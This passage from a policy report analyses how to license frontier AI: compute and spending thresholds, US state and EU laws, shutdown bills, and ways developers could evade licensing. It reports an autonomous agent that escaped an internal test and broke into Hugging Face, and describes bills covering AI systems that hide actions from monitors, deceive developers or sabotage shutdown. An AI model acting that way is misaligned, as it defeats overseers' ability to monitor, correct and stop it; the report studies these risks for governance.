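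Training FLOP thresholds also miss the compute a model uses to reason through each answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that worked through problems before answering, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that it would almost certainly have fallen below California's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if such methods become a main source of progress, many more companies may be able to build frontier models. Regulators could then no longer rely on watching a few known companies. This could happen even if pretraining kept improving, as long as other methods produced the same abilities more cheaply.

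Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best available measure before release. They recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. The two aims require moving the threshold in opposite directions.

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years to keep catching every model as capable as those it catches today. If training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, it would have to rise to between 1.6 × 10²⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period to catch only the largest models. The second threshold would be at least 100 times the first.

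A license meant to keep a dangerous ability under control would need the lower threshold, which would cover more developers every year, possibly more than the regulator could handle. The higher threshold would keep the regulator's work manageable, but some models would no longer need a license even though they were as dangerous as before. That might be acceptable if society had built defenses in the meantime, for instance by fixing the software flaws that such models could exploit.

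### Which problems a capacity threshold avoids

Measuring capacity avoids most disputes about what counts as training. A chip adds the same amount to a facility's capacity whether it is running a successful experiment, repeating a failed one, generating synthetic data or answering customers. Models also need chips to reason at length, so a company that offers a lot of long reasoning from one site would probably need a facility license. But a capacity threshold also covers sites that do only harmless work.

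A threshold for data center computing capacity has its own measurement problems. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so the same 100 chips could count as 10¹⁷ or 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A law would need to specify the precision and define which machines form one facility, for example when two buildings share a fast connection.

As chips get faster, ControlAI's threshold will cover smaller installations. If a future chip were ten times as fast as an H100, ten of them would reach it, and a law aimed at data centers could then cover a couple of servers in an office.

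Better algorithms weaken a capacity threshold about as much as a training compute threshold. If a developer needed only a tenth of the FLOP to reach the same ability, 10,000 H100s could train in 29 days a model that would previously have taken 100,000 H100s the same time, so an inspector who counted every chip correctly could still underestimate what the facility could do.

A spending threshold also avoids many technical disputes, since a company's spending includes its failed runs and synthetic data. It would raise accounting disputes instead, such as how to spread the cost of chips over several years, or how to divide the salary of an engineer who also works on ordinary software. Better algorithms remain a problem here too, because they let the same money buy a more capable model each year.

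### The thresholds lawmakers have chosen

None of the following measures creates a license of the kind ControlAI wants, but they show which triggers legislators have found acceptable.

| Measure | Training threshold | Company threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute | None | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 |
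| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | General-purpose model rules enforceable since August 2026 |

SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The $100 million test was meant to keep the bill from covering cheap models as the price of compute fell. At $3 per H100-hour, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would meet both the compute and cost tests. If the price fell below about $1.44, the same run would cost less than $100 million and no longer be covered. *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an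 earlier draft, lists a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous or more so. Exactly a year later, California enacted SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ figure but dropped the cost test and used revenue to set each developer's duties. Any developer above the training threshold must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. This spares smaller firms some work, but it does so even when their models are as powerful as a large company's.

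New York gave up a broader definition of covered models to match California. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 also covered models made by distilling a covered model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the final law uses California's thresholds. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in January, did not mention distillation in its definition of a frontier model. A developer that distilled a large model into a small one might therefore have to comply only for the large model.

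Illinois followed in July 2026. It went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit of large developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Like New York, it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage barred large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they filed this statement and paid a fee. In this report's terms, that is a registration duty backed by a ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

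The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can add a dangerous model below the threshold. This makes mistakes in the threshold less serious, although someone still has to notice the smaller model. Another way to catch specialized models is to set a lower threshold for them, as US investment rules do. These rules prohibit certain investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 10²⁴ FLOP for systems trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

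Changing a threshold has proved slow. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the existing one caught too many older models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi found that by April the Commission had not committed to an update. In California, the first yearly review of the SB 53 definitions is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. It can only make recommendations, so the legislature would still have to change the threshold itself.

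An automatic rule would be faster. Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the largest run was Grok-3's, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six of the models with numerical estimates would have exceeded it. But regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. One company's enormous run could also raise the threshold for everyone and exempt its rivals from licensing, even though their models would be no safer.

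## Detecting a violation and stopping it

Enforcing a licensing law takes four steps, and failure at any of them can make the license ineffective. The government has to find the companies and sites the law covers, learn what they are doing, judge whether it breaks the rules, and stop any violations.

### Finding who is covered

Regulators can detect large data centers by their electricity use. The 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues described draws at least 1.25 kilowatts per H100, about as much as an average American home. At that rate, a facility at the 2023 executive order's capacity threshold, with about 100,000 H100s, would need at least 125 megawatts. Its operator would have to buy this power from a power company, which would then know about the site, or generate it on site, as xAI did in Memphis.

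A regulator can also estimate how many chips a site has from its power capacity. Colossus 1 in Memphis has more than 300 megawatts. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that would be enough for about 240,000 GPUs, and the published figure is over 220,000. Estimates for other sites could be much further off, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity and an operator may have power it doesn't use yet.

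This method fails for small facilities. ControlAI's threshold of about 100 H100s corresponds to a power draw of 125 kilowatts, roughly what a hundred homes use, and plenty of ordinary businesses use that much. A regulator enforcing such a low threshold would depend on operators to report themselves.

Satellite images can help locate a large site and show when its power and cooling equipment arrived. They are less useful for telling AI from other computing, since the chips are indoors. Someone looking only for new construction could also miss a data center in an existing building. xAI's Memphis data center opened in a former appliance factory about three months after the company leased the building, so images taken a year apart might have shown the same roof.

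The regulator could also check facilities' declarations against chip sales. Suppose sellers reported delivering a million advanced chips to American buyers, while licensed facilities declared only 900,000. The missing 100,000 would be enough for a cluster at the executive order's threshold. They might be in a warehouse or scattered among small sites, but the regulator would have reason to ask where they were. It would have to trace the chips past the first buyer, which may be a financing company that leases them to someone else.

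Developers are harder to spot than data centers. A developer might be a few hundred people in an ordinary office, using rented machines in another state. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, mentions the startup Safe Superintelligence, which was reportedly worth $32 billion while its website contained about 320 words. The government could find such a company through its compute provider's billing records, but only if it already knew about the data center.

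The other approach is to make developers identify themselves. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a public register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners. To count as large, a company must have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Over the previous three years, it must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue. A startup that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would not have to register. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the register to smaller developers as algorithms improve.

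Individual models are the hardest to find, especially if a company keeps them for its own staff. A data center license therefore has a clear advantage in detection, provided its threshold is high enough that the regulator can find the buildings without help.

### Learning what they are doing

A data center operator can usually tell how much computing a tenant does, but not what the tenant's model has learned. The government has to get that information from the developer or from someone with access to the developer's work.

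Incident reports are one way to detect a violation. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if they cause no harm. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow 15 days. That seems too long for some of the incidents it covers, since an AI system that has escaped its developer's control could do a lot of damage in two weeks.

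A developer can only report what it has noticed, and it may be slow to look for things it would have to report. The FRONTIER Act would therefore give outside evaluators continuing access to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, evaluators could see unredacted records at any time. This arrangement resembles the embedded evaluators that Marius Hobbhahn recommended to the Senate. The access would give the government a much better view of unreleased models than it could get from a data center, though only at a handful of companies.

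A data center operator's reports are easier to verify than a model developer's. If an operator reports having 20,000 chips, an inspector can visit and count them. To check a developer's report that its model showed no dangerous behavior, an evaluator may have to repeat weeks of tests, and those tests could still miss such behavior.

### Judging whether it breaks the rules

Engineers and security auditors know how to check many of the conditions in a facility license, so a new regulator could hire people who have done similar inspections. The regulator would find it harder to judge whether a site could resist spies from a powerful country, but most breaches of a facility license would be fairly easy to prove.

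Judging a model takes rarer skills. A regulator would need AI researchers who can draw out abilities that a model does not readily show, along with specialists in fields such as virology and computer security. The regulated companies would be trying to hire the same AI researchers, probably for much higher pay. Even if the regulator hired capable people, they could disagree about whether the same results showed that a model was safe enough.

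The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. The institute, which opposes licensing, favors building on this voluntary work. It endorses a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies give CAISI any model with substantially new abilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law, but a company could refuse, or release the model regardless of what CAISI found.

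A regulator cannot avoid this work by relying on training compute. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk." It recommends combining a compute threshold with tests for dangerous abilities, checks for changes made after the main training run, and attention to how the developer releases the model.

The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the judging of AI developers to private evaluators, the only organizations the bill would license. To get a license, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers. Once licensed, it would decide whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them.

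Suppose a model is worth $5 billion to its users and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so the model would pass easily. But the calculation depends on knowing the 1%, and Hadfield, as well as Carpenter and Ezell, found that there is no established way to measure such a risk. The standard also weighs benefits to a model's users against harm to people who may never have used it.

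Evaluators would have a strong reason to be careful. The government would have to revoke an evaluator's license if a model the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But evaluators would be immune from most lawsuits over a disaster, and developers would hire their own evaluators, so a strict evaluator might lose business to a more lenient one. The government would therefore need to check the evaluators' work.

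In the United States, a court might also shift the burden of proof to the government. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. These would probably include clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. That duty would remove much of the difference between a license and a stop order. The risk is probably lower for a facility license, because it covers machines and security rather than the publication of a model.

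### How the US government restricted two companies' models

In June 2026, the US government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress traces the events to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary testing framework and a clearinghouse for AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to cooperate on fixing software flaws. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

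Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export license for a particular product. Mills says this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The government therefore did require a license, but only after the models' release, and the requirement concerned foreign access rather than whether Americans could use the models safely.

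The letter covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Cody (2026) explains in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The administration lifted the controls on July 1, 19 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. Cody thinks the reversal showed that the restriction was hard to maintain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

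On June 26, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to make the model generally available that day. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration approved a broad release on July 8. The request delayed the launch by 12 days without an order or other formal decision that OpenAI could challenge.

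These cases show that a government can act quickly against a model that runs as an online service. A single letter took two of the most capable models out of public use. Both developers cooperated, so neither restriction required help from a data center operator. Acting quickly would have achieved less if Anthropic had published the weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's framework leaves out open models, including those from Chinese developers.

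The government's decision about Anthropic was less impressive than the speed with which it acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Amazon apparently found a "jailbreak" (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules), which prompted the order. It criticizes the administration for acting without a formal testing process or an agreed standard for what makes a model too dangerous to release. A licensing law could require the government to choose its tests before an emergency, though it would not guarantee good ones.

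The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department had a statute to rely on, and Just Security considered a statute necessary for any compulsory permit. But according to Transformer, the department used export control law for a purpose it was not designed for. The dispute ended in an agreement, which left open whether the department could do the same to another company.

Secrecy made it harder for other developers to learn from the case. Because the testing framework was still unpublished in October, Conner could not tell who had access to it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer planning a release could infer that the government might object, but not what would satisfy it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to make that power explicit and temporary,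 with public disclosure and court review.

### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on July 23, 2026, that would give the government an explicit power to stop a model. Neither bill would create a license, since a developer could go ahead until the government intervened.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
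| When | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident has already occurred |
| Can it stop training? | Yes | No express power |
| Can it stop internal use? | Yes | Unclear |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit stated |
| Court review | After a final order | Available if the company petitions within 60 days |
| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

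The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before an incident, but only if it foresees more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The bill that Anthropic circulated covers much the same harms, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before persuading a judge. If testers found that an unreleased model could guide someone through building a biological weapon, the Commerce Department might be able to stop work on the model before anyone used it, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it would have to wait for an incident.

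But that bill would allow a response to much less severe incidents. It would allow one if an AI system hid its actions from a monitoring program or interfered with an instruction to shut down, even if nobody was hurt. If the system had caused damage, the bill would require 10 deaths or $100 million in losses. Such incidents could be early signs of a much larger danger that the government could not yet prove was imminent.

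The bills also differ in which of a company's activities they cover. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers development, deployment and internal use. A developer might still dispute whether it covers a training run that has used only half of the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model, but the bill does apply to companies that have only begun to train one.

The AI Kill Switch Act lists powers to stop inference, cut off users and shut down a system, but none to halt training. An order to stop inference might still interrupt reinforcement learning, since the model has to run to attempt its tasks. The bill applies only to companies that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a developer that kept all its models to itself would be exempt. It is unclear whether the bill would cover the unreleased models of a company that does meet those conditions.

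The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," so it might not cover the breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed it two days before the bill's introduction. The government could argue that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment, but it would be safer for Congress to rewrite the exception so that a company could not avoid an order by showing that a dangerous escape had started as an experiment.

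The AI Kill Switch Act would do more to prepare companies for a shutdown. They would have to maintain the ability to suspend a particular user or pattern of use, as well as to shut down the whole system. If Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users from American ones in June, it would not have needed to turn its models off for everyone. The bill would also require the government to use an audit, remote data or an inspection to verify that a company had obeyed.

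The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent check, even though it covers the activities that would be hardest for outsiders to observe. Customers would quickly notice if a developer kept selling a banned model, but not if it carried out a secret training run. A data center operator's records would be valuable evidence here because they could show whether the developer's chips had stopped running.

#### What the FRONTIER Act would have changed in June

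The FRONTIER Act would normally require the department to give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, though the Secretary could skip this in an emergency. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the department would then have 30 days to reach a decision. The department would have to show that the evidence supported its order.

A restriction as short as the one in June could still avoid most outside scrutiny. An initial order can last 45 days, and during that time courts could review it only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The department would have to send Congress a copy within three days. It would not have to publish the order unless the order became final, though it would have to publish a decision to lift the order.

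The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official tried to use another law for the same purpose. This clause might not have prevented the June letter, because the government could have cited a less severe national security risk instead. But it might prevent a data center regulator from cutting off a developer because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless the facility licensing law expressly referred to the clause.

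#### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had passed by late November 2026. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists that act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee. Its lead sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, was pressing for a vote before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. Any bill that does not pass by then will have to be reintroduced.

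The House has been slow to vote on AI bills that were further along than the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act is also still changing. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own rules on reporting, audits and transparency for frontier AI. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revision that would let states keep stronger protections, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of November.

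### Whether the government can order a data center to act

The European Union already has similar powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has a weaker basis for stopping a training run than the FRONTIER Act would give the US government.

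These EU powers apply to companies that provide models. The Commission could use them on a cloud company that also provides its own model, but it could not use them to order an ordinary data center operator to disconnect a tenant. The June letter in the United States likewise went to a model developer, Anthropic.

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to some cloud companies. A cloud company that ran another developer's model and sold access to it could be covered if it earned enough from the service. One that only rented out machines would probably not be covered, because the test is who offers the AI system, not who owns the chips.

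The FRONTIER Act comes closest to reaching data centers. An emergency order would bind anyone who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. A data center operator that kept running the model after the government sent it a copy of the order might face penalties of $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could bring prison terms. A court would have to decide whether renting out the machines counted as participation. The order would also have to name a developer, so the government could not issue one against an unidentified customer whose activity looked dangerous.

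Even on a broad reading, the bill would only make an operator stop helping. It would not require the operator to know its customers, keep useful records, or be able to disconnect a customer within minutes. A facility license could require all of this in advance and let the regulator give orders directly to the operator.

That would matter most when the developer refuses to cooperate or has lost control of its system. The AI Kill Switch Act treats it as an emergency when an AI system sabotages its own shutdown, but its main remedy is to order the company to shut the system down, and the developer's controls may have already failed. The data center operator could still cut the power if it knew which machines to disconnect, though this would stop the system only if no copy was running elsewhere.

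## How each kind of license can be avoided

Some developers may try to avoid a licensing law, either lawfully, by rearranging their work, or unlawfully, by hiding it. Others will fall outside the law without trying, because they found a cheaper way to build the same model. Legislators can close many of these gaps with careful drafting, but closing others would require other countries' help.

### Moving the work abroad

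A US facility license covers only data centers in the United States. A developer that disliked the license's conditions could build a data center in another country or, much faster, rent space in an existing one there. Its researchers could stay in California and connect over the internet.

The best evidence that this works comes from how Chinese companies have responded to American export controls on advanced chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, call rented computing "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips. They cite reports that users linked to China have rented computing through intermediaries in permissive countries, which hid their identities.

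The US government has started to close this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced an interim rule on remote access to advanced computing in overseas data centers (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes the rule as aimed at China's access. A milder bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

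An American developer, by contrast, can already buy the chips at home, so it would go abroad only to avoid the license. The export cases therefore suggest that a rented foreign data center can replace a local one, but they aren't evidence that many American companies would make the switch.

One remedy is to export chips only to data centers that screen their users and submit to audits, which experts consulted by Tang and Tran thought "quite doable." Congress could also require these data centers to turn away any American developer without the necessary license. This would not work for data centers that use Chinese chips, but most developers prefer American ones.

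The conditions also fail if the chips end up somewhere else. Tang and Tran note that buyers can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can conceal the real user. In recent cases, Chinese firms appear to have obtained advanced chips through intermediaries. Closing one path can also lead more buyers to use another, so stricter cloud rules might increase smuggling.

Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country some of its newest chips are in. Early prototypes of this kind of technology were accurate only to within a few hundred miles, which could produce false alarms near borders, but inspectors could still use it to decide where to look first. A Senate bill from August 2026 would require a yearly assessment of China's AI capabilities that also tracks attempts to evade export controls, according to Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). That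 would give legislators a better idea of how common diversion is.

The other licenses are harder to escape by moving. A license to release a model can apply to anyone who offers the model in the country, wherever they trained it. A developer license can also cover a company's foreign work, so to escape it the company would have to move its headquarters and might have to give up its American customers. Congress could also require American companies to get a license for training abroad, but inspectors would need the host country's permission to visit the site.

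If several countries adopted similar rules, developers would have fewer places to go. Heim and Egan warned in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023) that if the United States acted alone, customers might leave for less regulated countries and American cloud companies might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. They recommended starting with places that have many data centers, such as the EU, Britain and Japan. Leahy and Alfour want an international agreement whose penalties might include export controls on countries that build data centers above a set level.

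Even if no American company moved abroad, foreign developers would carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused AI development by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A license would slow American developers less than a pause would, but it would have just as little effect on Chinese developers that don't sell in the United States.

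### Spreading the work over several sites

The largest developers already train models across several buildings, for reasons unrelated to regulation. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart (GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*). One of its managers describes "a network of sites supporting that one job" (Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*). By November 2026, limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single data centers (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*).

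Epoch AI also estimated the cost of a much larger version, a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States. The network connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers, and training would take at most 5% longer.

This would not let anyone avoid a facility license. The smallest of the 23 sites would have 300 megawatts, more than twice what a facility at the 2023 executive order's capacity threshold would need. All 23 would therefore require a license even under that high threshold. The regulator would still have to recognize that the 23 licensed sites were working on the same model. A law could deal with this by requiring operators to report connections between sites and by counting machines that work on one job as a single facility.

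Companies also have reasons to keep their chips together. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because a network of sites has more points of failure and needs permits in several places. Developers are still planning bigger individual sites. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* lists a Google DeepMind site planned for October 2027 and a Meta site with nearly twice as much compute planned for January 2028.

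To avoid a facility license, a developer would have to use sites that are each too small to need one. Some projects already train models over ordinary internet connections, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that their largest models were trained with about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. The compute used by these projects was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips. Dividing the work also makes training less efficient, and a simple extrapolation suggests that a run spread over 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute for the same result.

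Rahman (2026) is more worried in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which estimates that a determined developer could use sites below any proposed registration limit to exceed the EU's training threshold with about $31 million of hardware, and California's with $3.8 billion. The $3.8 billion estimate is much less certain, because the largest published distributed training run used about 200 times less compute than California's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training methods keep improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training.

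A developer could also rent from several cloud companies and keep each rental below the reporting threshold, as money launderers do when they break up bank deposits. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says this will be hard to detect unless the cloud companies share information. Heim and Egan suggest using cryptography to let each company learn only whether a customer near the threshold is also renting a lot of compute elsewhere. This would protect other customers' privacy and reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors exchange data.

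Legislators could lower the threshold instead, but some of the experts Tang and Tran consulted pointed out that if a developer could split a job across roughly ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to verify and monitor many more researchers and startups who had done nothing suspicious.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress toward superintelligence, would go much further and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. Rahman, from the same institute, would also limit the chips' total memory, and considers chip registers and rewards for whistleblowers among the most effective safeguards. Such strict rules might be worth the trouble to enforce a worldwide ban, but they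 seem excessive for an ordinary data center license.

Model and developer licenses are harder to avoid by splitting a training run among several operators' data centers, because the run uses the same total FLOP and costs the company at least as much wherever the chips are. But no single operator's records would show the whole run, which would make the developer's reports harder to check. The regulator would have to combine records from several operators or rely on someone inside the company to come forward.

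### Getting the same ability from less compute

Developers can avoid a license by training more efficiently. Unlike most ways of avoiding a license, this saves money, so developers have good reason to do it even without a licensing law. Over time, model licenses triggered by training FLOP and facility licenses triggered by capacity both fail to cover a growing number of dangerous models.

Some developers might also keep their training compute just below the licensing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that uncertainty about what counts as training compute gives them room to do this. Regulators might respond by auditing how companies train their models, which would take both sides a lot of time and might not make anyone safer.

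Better algorithms also make existing data centers more powerful, which is one reason Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on construction. They think these sites might eventually run even superintelligence. A facility license can cover existing sites, but its conditions may become outdated. For example, an inspector might approve a site's security when it runs a harmless chatbot, but two years later the same machines might hold a model that foreign spies want to steal.

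The license could therefore require stronger security whenever the site hosts a more capable model, but the operator would have to learn from the developer or the regulator how capable each model is.

A developer license with a spending trigger should continue to cover the leading companies, because they have used better algorithms to build more powerful models rather than to cut their budgets. Rahman cites estimates that the efficiency of pretraining was tripling every year while the cost of training a frontier model grew 3.5-fold. Companies that copy an earlier model for a fraction of its original cost would escape the license.

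Restricting research into better algorithms is a more drastic remedy than triggers based on what a model can do. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would do this when the research advances toward superintelligence, and would also ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Restricting research would address the cause, but governments would have to decide which experiments scientists may carry out. That is far more intrusive than requiring a company to get a license, and compliance would be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

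### Dividing the company

Suppose a law requires a license from any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer that spends $1.6 billion could set up two companies that spend $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has several ways of dealing with this:

- *Veil piercing*, in corporate law, lets a court hold owners responsible for a company that they use as a front.
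- *Substantive consolidation*, in bankruptcy law, lets a court pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- The *integrated enterprise test*, in labor law, treats companies as one employer if they are closely connected, for example through shared management and ownership.
- *Common control tests*, in banking regulation, look at whether the same people or companies control several businesses.

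They expect these techniques to work even better on AI developers. So few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

This is convincing for a division that exists only on paper. Two halves of a frontier developer would need to share code, chips and unfinished models, and their agreements to do so would be good evidence that they were still one company. If the halves stopped sharing, they would escape the license but might no longer be able to build a frontier model.

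Veil piercing and substantive consolidation fit licensing less well than some of the other doctrines. Courts generally use them after something has gone wrong, such as a company failing to pay its debts, but a license has to apply before the company starts work. Congress would do better to write into the law a common control test that adds up the spending of every company in the group, much as California's SB 53 does with revenue.

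If a developer needed a license only once its research spending passed a set amount, it could pay an independent laboratory to do part of the research. This is harder to address because neither company would control the other. The law could count money that a developer spends on research by others, but legislators would have to distinguish this from ordinary purchases of software and data. No country has a developer license triggered by spending, so nobody knows how often companies would try this.

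Dividing the company does little to avoid the other licenses. A model takes the same amount of compute whichever subsidiary trains it, so the law only has to count every stage of training, even when different companies carry them out. A data center has the same number of chips however many companies lease them. If the law counts the capacity of the whole site, three operators in one building can't each claim to run a small facility.

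A tenant could still hide behind a shell company, so Heim and Egan would extend know-your-customer checks to the people who ultimately own and run large customers.

### Starting from an openly available model

Instead of training a model from scratch, a company can download one whose weights another developer has published and train it further. According to Rahman, the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used more training compute than any other published open model.

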